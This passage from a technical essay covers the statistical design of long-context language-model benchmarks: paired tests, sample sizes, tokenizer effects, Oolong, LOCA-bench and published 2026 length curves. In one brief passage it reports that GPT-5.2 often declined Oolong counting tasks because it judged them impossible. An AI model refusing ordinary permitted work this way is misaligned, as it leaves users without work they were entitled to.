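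A test for two separate groups of 100 questions gives a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a drop. The test ignores the fact that the same questions appear at both lengths, so it treats differences in difficulty between questions as noise. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset with the same kind of paired design, calls the unpaired test "both invalid and less powerful".

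The coin-toss calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The test also has an approximate form for larger numbers, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses when at least 25 answers differ.

Many benchmarks give partial credit, so a question's score can change without flipping between right and wrong. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test handles this by ranking the changes by size and comparing the sum of the ranks for gains with the sum for losses. If four questions change by −0.6, −0.4, −0.3 and +0.1, the losses have ranks 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9, and the gain has rank 1. Questions whose scores don't change don't count, as in McNemar's test.

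A tester can use a paired bootstrap to estimate the size of the drop, which a p-value doesn't show. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two scores together, and calculates the drop. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, the tester takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. In this example the range is roughly 3 to 17 points, so the added length almost certainly lowered the score, but the loss could be trivial or serious.

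The pairing also matters for intervals around an average. Huang and colleagues treat the scores at different lengths as independent when calculating the uncertainty of their area measure. But when every length uses the same questions, an easy set raises the scores at every length. Assuming independence then makes the interval for the average too narrow and the interval for a drop between lengths too wide.

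To compare two models' drops, the tester should calculate, for each question, how much more one model lost than the other and test those differences. Suppose a second model has 9 answers that go from right to wrong and 3 that go the other way, a drop of 6 points with a p-value of 0.15. This doesn't show that length hurts the first model and not the second. The difference between the drops is 4 points, and if the two models' changes are unrelated, its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 14.

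### Several lengths at once

A test with five length levels allows ten pairwise comparisons, four of them with the base score. If length has no effect and the tester makes four comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 20%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, which compares three prompts, begins with Cochran's Q, a single test of whether accuracy differs anywhere among them. It then runs McNemar's test on each pair and applies Holm's correction.

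Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Suppose the four longer levels give p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.03 and 0.20 against the base score. After the correction they are 0.016, 0.039, 0.06 and 0.20, so the third no longer counts as significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change how a result should be read. When Arjmandi deleted only filler from GraphWalks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.083, with a bootstrap interval from 0.021 to 0.164, but the corrected p-value is 0.877. Arjmandi corrected the p-values across every comparison in the study but not the intervals, so a reader who looked only at the interval, which excludes zero, would infer an effect that Arjmandi doesn't claim. With 50 samples, the gain may come from a handful of questions.

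### How many questions, and how many fillers

The number of questions a tester needs depends on how many answers change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time at the 5% level:

smallest detectable drop in points = 2.80 × √(share of answers that change / number of questions) × 100

The table applies it to two cases, one where 14% of answers change between two lengths, as in the example, and one where 30% do.

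| Questions per level | 14% of answers change | 30% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.8 points | 21.7 points |
| 100 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Wang and colleagues used 50 questions for the longest levels of Ada-LEval. A test of that size reliably detects only very large drops in score and will usually miss smaller ones.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula. Kotawala also warns against adapting an unpaired calculator by hand. Telling a score of 65% from one of 60% takes 1,028 questions when the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.30, but three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala tried lead to 515 if the user simply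 multiplies their output by one minus the correlation.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. LV-Eval's English needle test asks one question over 200 contexts, so it gives a lot of evidence about that question but very little about others. *CoRA-Bench* (2026), which tests methods for selecting passages before a model reads them, accounts for dependence by resampling whole families of related needles in its bootstrap. Accounting for dependence can change conclusions. Kotawala found that a benchmark could not separate 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs in one top-ten ranking, and that this rose to 6 of 9 after allowing for correlated results on questions in the same subject.

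Repeating each question with different filler also reduces noise, but new questions reduce it more. Suppose the true effect of length varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the choice of filler adds a random variation of 40 points to each result. Then:

standard error = √((30² + 40² / fillers per question) / number of questions)

With 100 questions and one filler each, the standard error is 5.0 points. Using four fillers per question reduces it to 3.6, but using the same 400 runs on 400 questions with one filler each reduces it to 2.5. Several fillers per question are still useful when good questions are scarce, or when the tester wants to know which questions length affects.

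The formula assumes that each question gets its own filler. In their version of *NOLIMA*, Banerjee and colleagues made three random books for each context length and inserted the needles into those. If one of the books at 400,000 characters happens to make the questions harder, it affects every question at that length, and adding questions won't average out the effect. The curve could dip there as a result.

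Rerunning a model on identical input changes its average accuracy less than choosing different questions does. *CoRA-Bench* ran a model three times on 500 BABILong questions with the full context. Accuracy stayed between 30.8% and 31.6%, while the bootstrap interval, which reflects the choice of questions, was 27.3% to 35.1%.

### Tokenizers

Comparing models also requires a common scale for length, and tokens don't provide one. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. Token counts from the most and least compact tokenizers differed by about 20% to 50% on most kinds, including essays and code, and by 100% on numbers and emojis. The difference can be far larger in languages other than English. According to *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), a Tamil text of 128,000 tokens under one OpenAI tokenizer has 33,249 under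 a newer one.

If a tester gives each model 100,000 of its own tokens, and model A's tokenizer needs 25% more tokens than model B's for the same text, model A reads only as much text as model B would encode in 80,000 tokens. On a scale where each level doubles the length, this shifts model A's curve by about a third of a step, so model A may look better at handling long contexts only because it read less text.

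Testers can fix this by giving every model the same text. Banerjee and colleagues set their levels in characters for this reason. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), which tests tracing citations between papers, uses the same prompt for every model and caps its length by whichever of three tokenizers counts the most tokens. But the same text fills a larger part of one model's window than another's, so testers still have to check that it fits each one.

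Tokenizers can affect the score as well as the length. Liu measured the probability each model gave to a four-digit code. The code is five tokens for some models and three for others, so Liu compared losses only within each model.

### Settings that change the curve

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero it always takes the most probable token, which should make results repeatable, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not allow this setting in Arjmandi's study, so they ran at their defaults. Arjmandi argues that the paired comparison largely cancels the extra variation. This is doubtful, because each answer has its own random error, and subtracting one score from another combines their errors. Over many questions, these errors make the average drop in score noisier without biasing it.

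A model can score differently on the same prompts even at temperature zero. Arjmandi scored the uncut GraphWalks contexts once for each of the two ways of cutting, using prompts that should have been identical. Haiku scored 0.582 the first time and 0.538 the second. Its gain from deleting filler would be 0.039 instead of 0.083 if measured against the first run. Verma found that changing only the software routine that computes attention altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

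The limit on reply length can distort the comparison more. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on the maths problems in GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024, because the lower limit cut off 59% of its replies. If a model writes more when the context is long, a tight limit makes its scores fall with length for reasons unrelated to how well it reads. Reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks before answering, also affects how scores change with length. In *CL-bench*, higher effort helped more models at longer contexts, so scores may fall more steeply at low effort than at high effort.

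### What a report should state

For the Varnby test, the main result could read: "On 400 questions with neutral filler, accuracy fell from 90% with the evidence alone to 75% at 128,000 tokens, a loss of 15 points (95% interval: 11 to 19). 68 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right." The reader also needs:

- the score at every length level, along with the base score and the no-context score
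- the number of distinct questions, and the number of fillers and runs for each
- the unit of length, the tokenizer if the unit is tokens, and the levels that fit each model's window
- the source of the filler and the positions of the evidence
- the exact model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and reply limit, and the share of replies that hit the limit
- the statistical test, the number of comparisons and the correction for them
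- the threshold behind any effective length, with the last level that passed and the first that failed
- each question's score at each level, so that others can calculate a different measure

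## Does the design measure understanding of a whole long text?

In the Varnby test, the model needs only one 150-token paragraph, which is about 0.1% of a 128,000-token context, and can ignore the rest. A high score shows that the model can find a short passage in a long input and use it. It doesn't show that the model could explain how Varnby changed over a century, or notice that two chapters of its history contradict each other, because no single paragraph contains enough information for either task.

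*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answers in most long-context benchmarks depend on a small fraction of the text, which a search system could often extract before the model reads anything.

Asking the same questions at every length makes the scores comparable, but it also requires all the evidence to fit into the shortest context, which gives the base score. The design therefore can't include a question that depends on the whole of a 300-page book. The evidence can still be several facts scattered through the text, as in BABILong.

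### Questions that depend on every item

Oolong drops this requirement. Each context in its artificial half is a list of short texts that each belong to one of a few categories, such as positive and negative. The model must categorize each text and then answer a question about the whole list, such as whether one category became more frequent after a certain date. There are 400 questions at each length, and the lengths double from 1,000 tokens to 4 million. Most models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

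A longer list makes the question harder even for a model that reads long and short texts equally well. Suppose a model handles each item correctly with probability 0.99, whatever the length of the list. The chance that it handles all n items correctly is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 items, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Scores may fall more slowly than this because mistakes can cancel out in a count, but we would still expect them to fall even if a longer text did not make the model worse at handling each item.

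Oolong's scoring rule for numerical answers makes scores fall more steeply as the context grows. An answer scores 0.75^d, where d is its distance from the correct number. A model that undercounts by 5% answers 19 when the correct number is 20, and scores 0.75. With ten times as many items, it answers 190 instead of 200 and scores 0.75^10, or about 0.06.

Bertsch and colleagues also gave the models the correct category of every item, so the models only had to find the relevant items and add them up. Four models gained between 0.79 and 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer lists. Most of the difficulty is therefore in keeping track of the items, and classification mistakes explain little of the fall.

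Some of the fall in scores comes from questions that models never answered. On 64.0% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning, although the input filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45% of the questions at 256,000 tokens but on only 11.8% at 512,000, and its score rose slightly. Bertsch and colleagues don't know why. Someone who saw only the curve might think that the model had read the longer lists better.

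### Marking against a recomputed answer

A shortened Oolong list needs a new answer key. Suppose a register of 400 Varnby households lists more farmers than fishermen, but the 100 households left after a cut include more fishermen than farmers. A model that counts them correctly will answer "fishermen", which is wrong under the original answer key.

Arjmandi's recomputed answers show how often this happens for questions about the most and least common labels. When only a quarter of the list remained, the recomputed answer matched the original in 73% of the samples, so the old key would have been wrong for the rest. Even with the full list, the two matched only 94% of the time, perhaps because of ties.

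By the same figures, a model that read only a quarter of the list could still name the right label about 73% of the time, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used every item. Questions that ask for an exact count are a better check.

Recomputing the answers makes the marking fair, but the short version is still easier in one respect because it requires less counting. Arjmandi writes that removing items damages accuracy, yet none of the changes for the three Claude models was statistically significant. This may be partly because a smaller list can also be harder. For example, a lead of 130 to 120 shrinks to about 33 to 30, so fewer mistakes can reverse the order.

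A better design would vary the number of items and the context length separately. The tester could ask how many farmers there were in Varnby, using a register of 50 or 200 households, and place each register in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Comparing the two lengths with the 200-household register would be an ordinary fixed-question test in which the model has to use all of a fairly long document. Comparing the two registers at the same length would measure how much the extra counting lowers performance.

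### GraphWalks and MRCR

GraphWalks, in which the model traces the points it can reach in a network, is harder to classify. Some of the extra links in a larger network may be relevant, which gives the model more evidence to find, and an early mistake also makes it miss everything beyond that point. The other extra links are filler, like the ones Arjmandi removed. A tester could separate the effects of more evidence and more filler by reporting the number of relevant links along with the length.

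In MRCR, the model has to reproduce one of the replies to a repeated request. The hardest version has eight identical requests, and that number stays the same as the conversation grows. The evidence is therefore nearly constant, and the added text consists of similar material that serves as distractors. Bertsch and colleagues see MRCR as a test of basic counting, since the model mainly has to work out which reply is the right one.

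### The same instructions with more data

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading email and then editing a spreadsheet. Its context grows as it works because the results of each tool call are added to it. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested how agents perform when the same task involves more data.

Zeng and colleagues adapted 15 tasks from an existing agent benchmark. In one, the agent collects the dates of final exams from a university's course website and from emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. The tools work on simulated versions of services such as Google Calendar and Snowflake, which a program fills with as much data as the tester wants. They measured the size of an environment as the number of tokens in all the tool results that an agent would need to read. They used seven sizes and randomly generated five environments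 for each task at each size, which gives 75 samples per size and 525 in total. A script checks the end result and marks the task as either solved or failed.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The windows and sizes are in thousands of tokens.

| Model | Window | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
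| GPT-5.2 | 400 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

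These models date from late 2025 and have successors, so the scores are out of date. All seven models lost at least 46 points between the smallest and the largest environment. Claude did best up to 96,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2 did best beyond that. Zeng and colleagues give Claude an average of 68.1, which leaves out the largest size. Its average over all seven sizes is 60.5, still the highest of any model tested.

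Zeng and colleagues describe the "task semantics" as fixed, which means that the instructions stay the same while the evidence changes. In the exam task, the program creates more courses at larger sizes, and each course can add an exam to the spreadsheet. It can also add exceptions, such as courses without an exam, and irrelevant announcements. Every size has its own random data, so the correct spreadsheet also differs. The control is as strong as in Oolong, and a schedule with more exams likewise gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

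LOCA-bench still has an advantage over benchmarks that use different tasks for short and long texts, because it uses the same 15 tasks at every size. It is also closer to a real use of long contexts than a test that asks for a planted sentence. In one run, the agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. In another, it didn't look at the existing file and used the wrong column names. A test that asks for a single fact would not reveal either kind of failure.

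The size of the environment also affects how much of a run fits in the model's window. When a run became too long, the set-up dropped the oldest text. In the 128,000-token environments, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, partly because it had to fetch information again after losing it. Gemini's window was large enough for every environment, but its score still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%, so the window can't fully explain the drop.

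The second is how much the agents read. From about 96,000 tokens upwards, most of them made no more tool calls as the environments grew, although there was more to read. One agent had to search a shop with more than 200 products for those that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found none that did, and stopped. Gemini's runs in the 128,000-token environments averaged only 101,000 tokens, including its own writing, so on average it can't have read everything it needed. The sizes in the table therefore describe the data available to the agent, which can be more or less than the length of its context.

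Agents also did better when they could avoid reading everything. Zeng and colleagues let them write programs that call the tools and return only the final result. In the 128,000-token environments, this raised GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%, and it shortened their runs. GPT-5.2's gain is eight tasks out of 75, so its size is uncertain. Claude rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of this method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own. A program can go through all 200 products without stopping early, and the model then needs to understand only the result.

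### More steps towards the same answer

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the facts and the required result the same and lengthens only the route to them. For example, an agent may have to look up a link and prepare an export before it can open a document that was freely available in the original task. On 105 tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 86.67% to 28.57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 85.71% to 26.67%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell the most, from 82.86% to 5.71%, possibly because the researchers used its failures to decide when to stop making a task harder.

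Extra steps explain these losses better than extra text does. On 15 of the tasks, removing the added dependencies raised DeepSeek's success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent had been running out of turns, and its average fell from 50.0, the maximum allowed, to 19.1. So even when a test keeps the answer and the facts fixed, scores can fall because the task takes more steps rather than because the text is harder to understand.

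*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Fang of *LastingBench*) held the total length constant and looked at how much text each question depends on. The models read the log of a guessing game in which an agent tries to identify a hidden item. Some questions are about the game's feedback on the guesses, and others about the replies from a search tool. For each group of questions, the researchers calculated how many tokens a model must read to collect the evidence. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy with logs of 128,000 tokens.

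| Question about | Tool replies in the log | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Long | 536 | 68.2% |
| Feedback | Short | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Tool replies | Short | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Tool replies | Long | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as the evidence grows, even though the logs are equally long. The four groups contain different questions and logs, so this is only a correlation. But it suggests that a length curve measured with questions about a 150-token paragraph will overestimate accuracy on questions that depend on 10,000 tokens.

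### Leaving texts at their natural length

Another way to test whole documents is to keep them at their original length. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, argue that this gives stronger evidence about length than cutting or padding, because cutting can remove information and padding adds artificial text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 reading questions, each with its full text. The average F1 score was 0.565 for texts that filled up to 40% of the model's 131,072-token window, and about 0.30 for those that filled half of it. They place the threshold for this drop at 43.2% of the window, or about 57,000 tokens.

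Each question is asked at only one context length. Half the questions come from SQuAD, which uses short passages, and half from NarrativeQA, which uses whole stories. According to the study, the SQuAD texts fill 5% to 10% of the window and the NarrativeQA texts 20% to 95%. The first figure is doubtful, since the study also reports that the SQuAD texts average 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the window. Comparing the shortest texts with the longest therefore means comparing two datasets.

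The drop falls within the range of lengths NarrativeQA covers, so the change of dataset can't be its only cause. But the longer stories have different questions from the shorter ones. NarrativeQA includes both film scripts and books, and books are usually longer, so the kind of text may change with length too. The study's five methods for locating the threshold gave similar results, but this is weak support because all five analysed the same 1,000 answers and would share any bias in them.

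NarrativeQA would allow a better test. People wrote its questions from summaries of the stories, and the dataset includes those summaries. A tester could ask each question once with the summary and once with the full story, both of which are natural texts. The two texts would also differ in wording and detail, so length would explain only part of any difference in scores.

*CL-bench* has the same problem in a different form. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts with new information, such as the laws of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Models solved less than 1% of the tasks without the context, so memorised answers contribute little to the scores. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 points lower in the longest group of contexts than in the shortest.

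However, task types are not evenly spread over the lengths. Tasks that require discovering patterns in data or simulating a system have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 for tasks that apply specialist knowledge. They are also the hardest type for nearly all the models. The longer groups probably contain more of them, which would lower the scores there even if length had no effect. The lengths are also unclear, because the longest group starts at 120,000 tokens but the longest input in the benchmark's statistics has 65,000.

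A real report is about one subject from beginning to end, so everything in it is potentially relevant, and the evidence for an answer may be spread over many pages. Neither is true of filler from unrelated essays. A score on natural-length texts is therefore more relevant to a user who wants to know how well a model answers questions about such reports. The score is little use for finding out whether shortening the reports would help, unless the model is also tested on a shorter version of the same text.

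### Do the scores predict results on real documents?

A fixed-question test would still be useful for judging whole-text comprehension if models that did well on the test also understood whole texts well. Some recent results show how this relationship can fail.

GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, but Bertsch and colleagues found that it did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, on the artificial half of Oolong. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly, or about 37% of all the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and answered 52.8% of those correctly, or about 17% of all the questions. It often declined because it considered the task impossible. So the MRCR result did not predict how often the model would try to go through a long list, which matters to a user as much as whether it can. Dou and colleagues report a similar reversal on *CL-bench*,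 where GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%. They conclude that strong results on existing long-context benchmarks don't guarantee success on theirs.

The other half of Oolong uses real documents, which allows a direct comparison. These are transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game where dice decide the outcome of many actions. Fans had counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and Bertsch and colleagues turned these counts into questions. Each context contains 1 to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

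Many models scored about the same on the artificial lists as on transcripts of the same length, which is encouraging for artificial tests. But DeepSeek-R1, which beat GPT-5-nano and o4-mini on the transcripts, scored below random guessing on the lists, where 56.3% of its attempts ended without an answer. A tester using only the lists would have rejected a model that was fairly good at the real task.

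Results on the transcripts also show that search can't always replace reading. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code instead of the full text, it scored 16.15 points lower with one episode and 17.67 points lower with two. A search that misses a few instances gives the wrong count. Still, counting spells is different from following a plot. Oolong tests whether a model takes account of the whole text, and its answers are exact because the questions are about quantities.

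Properly testing whether a fixed-question test predicts performance in real use requires many models. Strong models tend to score higher on every benchmark, so a correlation between average scores is little evidence of how length affects them. It is more useful to check whether the models whose scores drop most on the fixed-question test between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens also drop most when they get a full report instead of its relevant pages. Chroma's experiment with full and shortened chat histories is a good example of how to measure the second drop, since it used the same questions on material that resembles real use.

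### Length curves for models of 2026

AI companies publish some results by length, mostly on MRCR and GraphWalks. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on MRCR v2 8-needle, the version of MRCR with eight identical requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at 1 million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on contexts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, reports that the model's scores on this test are now close to the maximum. The website Agentpedia reports GraphWalks results for two Claude models, taken from the system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published in June. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

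| Test and model | Shorter contexts | Longer contexts | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) | Type of question, eight identical requests |
| MRCR v2, GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) | Type of question, eight identical requests |
| GraphWalks, Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) | Type of question |
| GraphWalks, Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) | Type of question |

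Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing". This seems right for finding one passage among several near-copies. GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4 points between the two ranges, on a test where GPT-5.4 had scored only 36.6% six months earlier. The result doesn't extend to tasks in which the evidence grows. GPT-5.2 had already done well on MRCR but declined to go through a long list.

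The published figures are also incomplete as length curves. Each curve has only two points, both at 256,000 tokens or more, and no base score, so it can't show any loss at shorter lengths. OpenAI doesn't say that the same requests appear in both ranges. It also reports the highest score at any reasoning effort, so the two points for one model may come from different settings. The MRCR score measures how similar the reply is to the correct text, so 96.3 doesn't necessarily mean that 96.3% of the replies were right.

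On GraphWalks, the two lengths use different networks, and a larger network may require more steps of tracing. Another result for Claude Mythos 5 suggests how much those extra steps could matter. In the benchmark's simpler task, the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one. At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on that task and 79.4 on the tracing task. This 18-point gap is larger than the 12 points it lost on the tracing task between 256,000 and 1 million tokens.
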